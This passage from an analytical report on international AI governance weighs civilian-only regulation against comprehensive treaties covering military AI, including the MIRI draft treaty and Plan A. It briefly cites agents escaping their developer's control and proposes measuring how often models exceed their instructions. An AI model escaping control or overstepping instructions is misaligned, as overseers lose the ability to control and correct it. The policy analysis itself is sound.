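| Moderate | 0.5 | 1 | 6 |
| Strict | 0.7 | 3 | 6.8 |

The values can also change after governments sign. If agents become harder to monitor and *e* falls from 0.5 to 0.3, the regime removes only 1.8 from the civilian risk, and an *m* of 2 would cancel the gain. If state programmes grow until *S* is 6 and *C* is 2, even a regime that halves civilian risk and moves nothing cuts total risk by only an eighth.

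The formula leaves out some effects. For example, safer commercial models might reduce *S*, because armed forces buy them. Adding risks is only an approximation, though a good one when they are small. Independent chances of 6 and 2 per cent give a combined chance of 7.88 per cent, rather than 8.

### Would dangerous work move into secret programmes?

Supporters of civilian regulation can point out that companies build most of the leading models and that governments mostly buy advanced AI from them. According to the UN panel, private firms produced 91 per cent of the notable models of 2025. The worst known case of agents escaping their developer's control also happened at a company.

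Supporters can also argue that the exemption does not create the state risk. Secret programmes are free of international rules today and would remain so if nobody founded the IAIO. The Pentagon requested $46 billion for computing infrastructure when no such regime existed, so that money belongs in *S*. Only work that moves because of the new rules counts towards *m*, and companies have little reason to move it. They sell models to millions of customers, and a model with civilian customers would stay inside the regime, so a company that took its best work into a secret programme would lose most of its market.

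The opposing case is that intelligence agencies most want the abilities that a regulator would be most anxious to restrict, such as finding unknown flaws in software. If a regulator refuses a licence for a powerful hacking model, an agency can commission the same model for itself, hire the engineers and run it on exempt chips. The amount of work that moves might be small, but it would be the most dangerous work, and it would face fewer outside checks. Rivals who noticed the engineers leaving might start secret projects in response, which would add to *m* even though no civilian work had moved in their own countries.

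Nuclear testing gives some support to both sides. The 1963 test ban treaty prohibited tests in the atmosphere, in space and underwater but exempted underground tests. The United States and the Soviet Union moved their tests underground and carried out hundreds more. The arms race continued, but the world was safer because rock contained the explosions and radioactive fallout fell sharply. Moving dangerous AI work into exempt military and intelligence programs may not reduce harm in the same way, because secrecy does not contain a model as rock contains an explosion.

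The value of *m* will be larger if armed forces already have spare chips, if engineers can easily change employers, if governments believe that a rival is ahead, and if a contract can exempt a commercial training run from the treaty. It will be smaller if civilian rules mainly require tests and security, which slow developers down without blocking any line of research.

In 2026 the supporters probably have the stronger argument, at least for moderate rules. When Anthropic refused the Pentagon's terms, the department turned to other companies rather than building a replacement. But this is imperfect evidence, because a government that could not buy what it wanted from any company would have much more reason to build it itself.

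### Evidence that could settle the question

Counting published models cannot show whether a state secretly leads in AI, because the count leaves out secret models. Accident counts likewise leave out accidents that are kept secret. The public knows about OpenAI's accidents because OpenAI let investigators in. States have hidden a lead before. Mathematicians at GCHQ, Britain's signals intelligence agency, worked out public-key cryptography in the early 1970s, a few years before academic researchers did, and the agency kept this secret until 1997.

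The movement of people and chips would be more informative. If displacement is serious, engineers should leave companies for defence laboratories soon after a strict rule takes effect, and the armed forces' share of new chips should rise faster than before. Researchers could compare countries that tightened their rules with countries that did not. Few frontier developers are based in the EU, the obvious place to run this test, so a small effect there would be weak evidence about the United States or China.

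Defence contracts can also indicate whether displacement is occurring. An agency that pays to adapt a licensed model still depends on civilian developers. If agencies begin to pay for their own large training runs, the evidence of displacement becomes much stronger, especially if a regulator has refused to license those runs. Many of these contracts are secret, but large ones often leave traces in budgets, construction permits and electricity demand.

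It would be harder to find out whether work becomes more dangerous in secret. Staff with security clearance could give the same model the same tasks at a commercial site and a classified one, then compare how often it exceeded its instructions and how long the operators took to notice. A government could publish these figures without revealing what the classified project was for. If the results were similar, moving a moderate amount of work to classified sites would matter little, but if the classified site did several times worse, even a small transfer could cancel the gains from the civilian rules.

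## Agreements that would cover civilian and state AI together

A government gains by moving dangerous work into a military programme only if the rules there are looser. An agreement that limited every large training run, whoever ordered it, would remove that incentive. A run above the limit would break the agreement even in a defence ministry's laboratory, whereas an agreement that covered only civilian AI would allow it.

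This is the main argument for a comprehensive agreement, but it works only if governments sign. In the earlier illustration, civilian AI carried a risk of 6 and state AI a risk of 2. A civilian regime that halved the civilian risk, but pushed work with a risk of 1 into secret programmes, left a total of 6. Suppose a comprehensive agreement halved both risks and secret violations added 1:

0.5 × (6 + 2) + 1 = 5

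The comprehensive agreement removes 3 of the original 8, while the civilian one removes 2. Let *p* be the chance that governments conclude the comprehensive agreement and *q* the chance that they conclude the civilian one. The comprehensive agreement is the better choice only if 3*p* is greater than 2*q*. If the civilian agreement had a 30 per cent chance, for example, the comprehensive one would need more than 20 per cent. Trager and colleagues are in effect assuming that its chances are much lower than that.

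### An atomic energy agency for AI

In May 2023 OpenAI's leaders suggested that the most advanced AI projects would eventually need an agency like the IAEA. The agency's inspectors would enter laboratories and test whether developers met safety standards. The IAIO would instead audit national regulators, which would oversee the laboratories.

Trager and colleagues object to modeling an AI agency on the IAEA. IAEA inspections mostly bind states without nuclear weapons, so an AI agency with the same rules would inspect the countries with the least advanced AI most strictly.

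They also object to how the IAEA handles violations. Its board can refer a country to the UN Security Council, which is slow and political. Iran's secret nuclear work came to light in 2002, but the board did not report the country to the Council until February 2006, and the Council imposed its first sanctions that December. As permanent members, the United States and China could each veto any action against them.

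The first objection applies to a copy of the IAEA, not to inspection in general. The United States and Russia inspected each other's missile sites under START I, so a treaty can bind the leading powers. The objection about the Security Council is harder to answer. Trade penalties don't need a Security Council vote, but they put little pressure on the United States or China, so the IAIO would have much the same difficulty with them.

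The IAEA's history also suggests that broad powers take time to acquire. Governments approved its statute in 1956, and the Non-Proliferation Treaty expanded its role only in 1968.

### The Conditional AI Safety Treaty

In *International Agreements on AI Safety*, Scholefield, Martin and Barten (2025) review proposals published since 2023 and recommend a treaty of their own. The treaty would "ideally" cover private and public sector models, for civilian or military use, and they say it needs both the United States and China to be effective.

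The treaty would require closer oversight of models above a compute threshold, which national AI safety institutes, such as Britain's AISI, would set and revise. The institutes would examine each of these models at intervals during training, with access to some or all of its internal workings. If an institute found an unacceptable risk, the government would have to make the developer pause. The treaty is conditional in that developers could build very large models as long as the models passed these examinations.

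Accredited private auditors would check each developer's security and risk management. Cloud companies would identify their customers and report how much compute each one used. Governments would track chips and allow inspections, perhaps by an international body.

This design has no military exemption and no special procedure for military laboratories. Scholefield and colleagues note that an institute may be able to run the most sensitive tests only on models from its own country, so other institutes would have to accept its results. An American institute would test the Pentagon's models, and China would be asked to trust the results. The IAIO has a similar problem because it relies on states to vouch for their own firms, and this treaty would extend that problem to their armed forces.

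The pause also depends on tests that cannot yet prove a model safe. AISI warned in 2024 that its evaluations could not certify that a model is safe. The treaty has no withdrawal terms, and a government would want them before it let anyone pause a military project.

Other proposals in the review differ widely on where regulation should begin. Miotti and Wasil suggest 10^21 FLOP, and the campaign group PauseAI suggests 10^25. Some would allow a single international laboratory to use more compute than anyone else. Tolga Bilge's draft treaty, for example, reserves models above 10^23 FLOP for a joint laboratory and bans everyone from exceeding 2.5 × 10^25. Scholefield and colleagues allow no such exception. A joint laboratory might give governments an alternative to secret national projects, but it would have to decide who could use the results.

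### A draft treaty against superintelligence

The most detailed comprehensive text is *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), by four researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American organisation that studies extreme risks from AI. It contains fifteen draft articles, each with a commentary. The paper defines superintelligence as AI so far beyond human ability that it could plan and carry out the destruction of humanity. The treaty would stop progress towards superintelligence until researchers knew how to build it safely, which might take decades.

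Each government would promise not to conduct training runs above the limits, and not to allow anyone in its jurisdiction to do so. The first promise would cover its armed forces and intelligence agencies.

| Training compute | Rule for companies and governments |
|---|---|
| Up to 10^22 FLOP | No approval needed |
| 10^22 to 10^24 FLOP | Advance report, approved methods only, and written approval from American and Chinese inspectors |
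| Above 10^24 FLOP | Banned, apart from exceptions for uses judged safe, such as medical technology |
| Above 10^23 FLOP of further training on an existing model | Banned |

Trager and colleagues would require a licence at 10^24 FLOP, the threshold at which this treaty would impose a ban. Scher and colleagues estimate that 50 to 100 models had passed that threshold by mid-2025. The treaty would let people keep using those models but would limit further training.

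Armed forces would find the middle band hard to accept. Before a training run above 10^22 FLOP, a government would have to report all its training code and data, and give international staff supervised access to the data. Read literally, these terms would require the Pentagon to get a Chinese inspector's written approval to train a model a hundredth the size of those the IAIO would license.

The treaty would also limit hardware. Any group of chips more powerful than 16 H100s, which cost about $500,000 in 2025, would have to be in a declared and monitored site within 120 days. Governments would update their registers every 90 days and give 14 days' notice before moving chips. On Scher and colleagues' optimistic assumptions, 16 H100s would take about a week to reach 10^22 FLOP and two years to reach 10^24. Anyone could therefore train small models in private, but a banned run would be very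 slow.

Compute limits alone would not stop progress, because better algorithms get more from the same chips. The treaty would therefore also prohibit some research, including work on more efficient training methods and better AI chips. Scher (2026), in *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research*, puts secret state projects first among the threats to such a ban. According to an analysis Scher cites, about half the innovations behind two leading models needed fewer than eight H100s to develop. No known method could reliably find every group of chips that small.

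### Military sites under the draft treaty

The draft has no military exemption, but its monitoring rules allow for secrecy. A sensitive site could have more automated checks, less physical access for foreigners and stricter security for inspectors. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that armed forces may want no monitoring at all and that other countries may see lighter checks as unfair.

Under the treaty, chips must be switched off at any site that inspectors cannot check well enough, and inspectors must be able to confirm that they stay off. Secrecy would therefore not exempt a site by default, but the lighter checks would be useful only if the technology for them worked. Most methods for checking a closed site still need research, so for the first few years armed forces might have to choose between admitting inspectors and giving up their larger AI systems.

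Any party could request an inspection of a suspected undeclared site, but the Executive Council would have to approve it by consensus. The council's first members would be the United States and China, so either could block an inspection of its own bases. If the council approved an inspection, the government concerned would have to open the site within 24 hours of the decision. Each country could face up to 20 such inspections a year.

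The draft models these inspections on the Chemical Weapons Convention, which gives a country no right to refuse a challenge inspection. Even so, Scher notes that no government has ever requested one. An inspection right that depended on the suspected country's consent would probably achieve even less between the two main powers, though it could still be useful for inspecting other countries.

The draft partly makes up for this. The United States and China would each run their own verification programme and receive everything the treaty's technical body learned. Governments would also have to offer asylum to foreign whistleblowers and protect anyone who reported a violation, including officials and contractors, from prosecution. A government hiding a military project would be unlikely to keep its promise not to prosecute, so asylum abroad would be the more realistic protection.

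### Force and withdrawal

The draft allows force as a last resort. If there were credible evidence that someone was trying to build superintelligence, a member could sabotage the project by cyberattack, seize its chips or bomb its data centre. Members would agree not to retaliate against proportionate action. Scher and colleagues argue that spelling this out would strengthen deterrence and make misuse easier to recognise.

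Such a threat might deter a small state, but using it against an American or Chinese military site would risk war between nuclear powers. Neither government could rely on the other's promise not to retaliate. Those two countries would have to keep to the treaty mainly out of their own fear of superintelligence.

The treaty would have no end date. A member could leave if extraordinary events threatened its supreme interests, but only after 12 months' notice. During that year it would have to destroy its larger groups of AI chips or hand control of them to the Executive Council. It would therefore lose the chips it had probably left the treaty to use, so a government that had decided to race to develop AI would have a strong incentive to break this rule.

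In *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, Finke (2026) suggests a shorter notice period of four months. If a country outside the treaty obtained enough chips to catch up, members would need time to respond, and the fastest large data centre so far took about four months to build. Finke also found that the arms control and environmental treaties in the study did not set criteria for ending their restrictions. Finke recommends a fixed period, after which a new organisation would decide the conditions for resuming AI development.

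The twelve-month notice period gives the remaining members longer to prepare for a country's departure, while the four-month period makes it easier for a cautious government to join. The shorter period may be necessary for military AI, because a government is unlikely to bind its armed forces to a treaty it could not leave during a crisis.

Scher and colleagues concede that there is no political will for their treaty yet, but they have a reason for not waiting. They think that large secret state facilities probably did not exist in 2025 and that governments may build them as they come to see AI's strategic importance. If they are right, starting with civilian AI has a drawback that Trager and colleagues do not account for, because each year that only companies face limits gives states time to build sites that a later agreement would have to find.

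Delay also weakens the draft in what it covers. The draft mainly controls training, on the assumption that running the models of August 2025 would do little to advance AI research. But AI now reportedly writes most of developers' new code. If finished models can do much of the research themselves, inspectors would have to monitor what armed forces use their models for, which would be far more intrusive than measuring training runs.

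### Plan A

The AI Futures Project, a non-profit led by the forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo, published *AI 2040* in July 2026. *AI 2040* recommends a joint slowdown by the United States and China, called "Plan A", and describes it in a year-by-year story. In the story, the two governments' actions delay the arrival of superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. According to Axios' *First look* (2026), the group thinks people can delay superintelligence until the world is ready but cannot prevent it.

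Scott Alexander, who wrote small parts of the plan, explains the agreement in *Introducing Plan A* (2026). The two countries would take joint control of the supply of new chips, locate the existing ones and move nearly all of them into licensed data centres that each side could audit. Companies would keep training models there, under a ceiling on capability that both countries would raise together. In the mid-2030s they would stop at models about as capable as the most gifted humans and use them to work out how to make more powerful ones safe.

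The plan has no separate category for military data centres, because all new and existing AI chips are meant to go to the audited sites. It accounts for some cheating. The AI Futures Project estimates that the two governments could find 98.5 per cent of existing chips. Alexander asks readers to assume that China hides the other 1.5 per cent and uses them to build the most dangerous military AI it can. The group calculates that China would then need more than ten years to gain a decisive advantage.

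Even 1.5 per cent could be a lot of computing power. If a country had 10 million chips, each as powerful as an H100, it could hide 150,000. Under the assumptions used earlier for exempt chips, these could perform about 4.7 × 10^26 FLOP in 90 days, nearly as much as it took to train Grok 4. A single site would need about 210 megawatts, so the country would probably have to scatter the chips, which would slow large training runs. The hidden project would also fall behind the audited ones as they grew. But the ten-year estimate depends on how fast algorithms improve, and a breakthrough could shorten it.

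The plan also depends on who learns of such a breakthrough. In the discussion of the AI Futures Project's announcement, one reader wanted to restrict the publication of AI research and station Chinese officials in American laboratories and Americans in Chinese ones. Another replied that both governments would then know about any very efficient algorithm, and each could run it without the other finding out. Publishing the research would let outsiders assess the danger, but would also give the algorithm to everyone else.

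Alexander thinks that China could plausibly agree, because it shares American worries about losing control and is behind, so an enforced tie would improve its position. Friedman, in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility*, sees the enforced tie as the main obstacle. He argues that the plan becomes less acceptable to Washington the more it helps Chinese firms catch up, but that Beijing would see an agreement preserving a large American lead as containment. He adds that even if both countries recognize the same danger, they would still have to settle who inspects infrastructure linked to the armed forces.

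This objection is persuasive. Plan A is much more specific about finding chips than about settling disputes between two rivals, such as when one wants to raise the capability ceiling and the other refuses. But Plan A does not assume the agreement will last forever. Alexander points out that START I and its successor held for decades before lapsing in 2026, while the 2015 nuclear agreement with Iran barely survived two years. The plan therefore aims to finish the safety work within a decade or two.

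### Talks between the United States and China

The only negotiations that could lead to a comprehensive agreement are at a much earlier stage. President Trump and President Xi's meeting in September 2026 led to the announcement of a dialogue on AI and a channel for reporting incidents. In November, statements in Shenzhen mentioned minimum guardrails for AI and keeping humans involved in military decisions.

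The September announcement concerned ways to communicate. The November statements went further, but they described principles and set no binding limits on either country. "Minimum guardrails" could mean anything from a shared list of dangerous capabilities to a rule on training. It is also unclear whether the two countries have met for the dialogue. That matters because an earlier series of official AI talks stalled after opening in Geneva in May 2024.

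The statement on military decisions continues a position from November 2024, when President Biden and President Xi affirmed that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. Both statements are about how armed forces use AI, so neither would stop a defence ministry from training a dangerous model. But they somewhat weaken the case that civilian AI is the easier place to start, because the two governments have found some common ground on military AI while the United States continues to reject international regulation of its companies.

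An incident channel would be most valuable if it covered accidents in military laboratories, which no other forum covers. If each government reported only its companies' incidents, the channel would leave out military accidents, just as a civilian regime would.

Scher and colleagues describe a hypothetical route from such contacts to a full treaty. The two countries would begin with a joint declaration, including a promise not to be first to use AI in cyberattacks on critical infrastructure. They would then set up secure communication channels, warn each other before large training runs, and exchange confidential annual reports on their most consequential AI systems. The reports would give each system's purpose, abilities and hardware, but not its algorithms. The countries would negotiate binding limits and test the inspection methods only after these steps. The announcements of 2026 belong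 to the first two stages of this route.

Nuclear testing shows that a staged approach can be useful at each stage but take decades. The 1963 treaty did not cover underground tests, partly because they were hard to detect. In 1974 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to limit those tests to 150 kilotons, and in 1996 governments adopted a ban on all nuclear tests. The United States and China have never ratified that ban, and it is still not in force.

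### Proposals to pace AI development

Employees of AI companies have also called for a slowdown. On 28 July 2026 more than 1,100 of them published an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier*, asking the US government to support an international effort on tools to "deliberately pace" automated AI development, in which AI systems do much of the work of building their successors. They proposed no binding rules, leaving those for later. Tools that measured or limited computing could work in both commercial and military data centres, but governments would have to agree to install them in the military ones.

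Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, made a more specific proposal that November in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. He wants a law that would require frontier laboratories to assess risks, accept outside testing and admit evaluators. The government could block risky training. A company might also have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. He opposes a general pause.

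If enacted as a law for frontier laboratories, this plan would bind companies and have the government supervise them. It would cover a Pentagon project only if Congress included it in the law, and a Chinese project only through an international agreement. A wait of two or three months would probably push little work into secret programmes, but the power to block training might push more.

The heads of OpenAI and Google DeepMind backed Amodei's call for a slowdown in September, but David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, dismissed the November plan as "regulatory capture".

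### Three designs compared

A civilian agreement can be combined with a comprehensive one. The most practical combination would start with civilian rules, a declared total of military chips, and a duty to report accidents involving either civilian or state AI, then add limits on state training as verification improved. Its weakness is that governments could stop after any stage.

| | Civilian only | Comprehensive | Staged |
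|---|---|---|---|
| **Examples** | The IAIO | The Conditional AI Safety Treaty; the draft by Scher and colleagues; Plan A | The hypothetical route by Scher and colleagues; civilian rules that later extend to states |
| **Scope** | Companies and ordinary government services | All large training runs, including military ones | Communication, disclosure or civilian rules first; limits on state training later |
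| **Consent** | Armed forces lose little directly, but the United States still objects to international limits | Hardest to obtain, because rivals would examine military work | Easier at first, but governments must agree again at each stage |
| **Verification** | National regulators inspect firms; military sites stay closed | Chip tracking and checks inside military sites, many of them not ready | Starts with declarations and adds inspections as methods improve |
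| **Main gaps** | State projects, and work that moves into them | Hidden chips, small-scale research, and major powers that block inspections or leave | State projects can grow while talks continue, and the process may stall |
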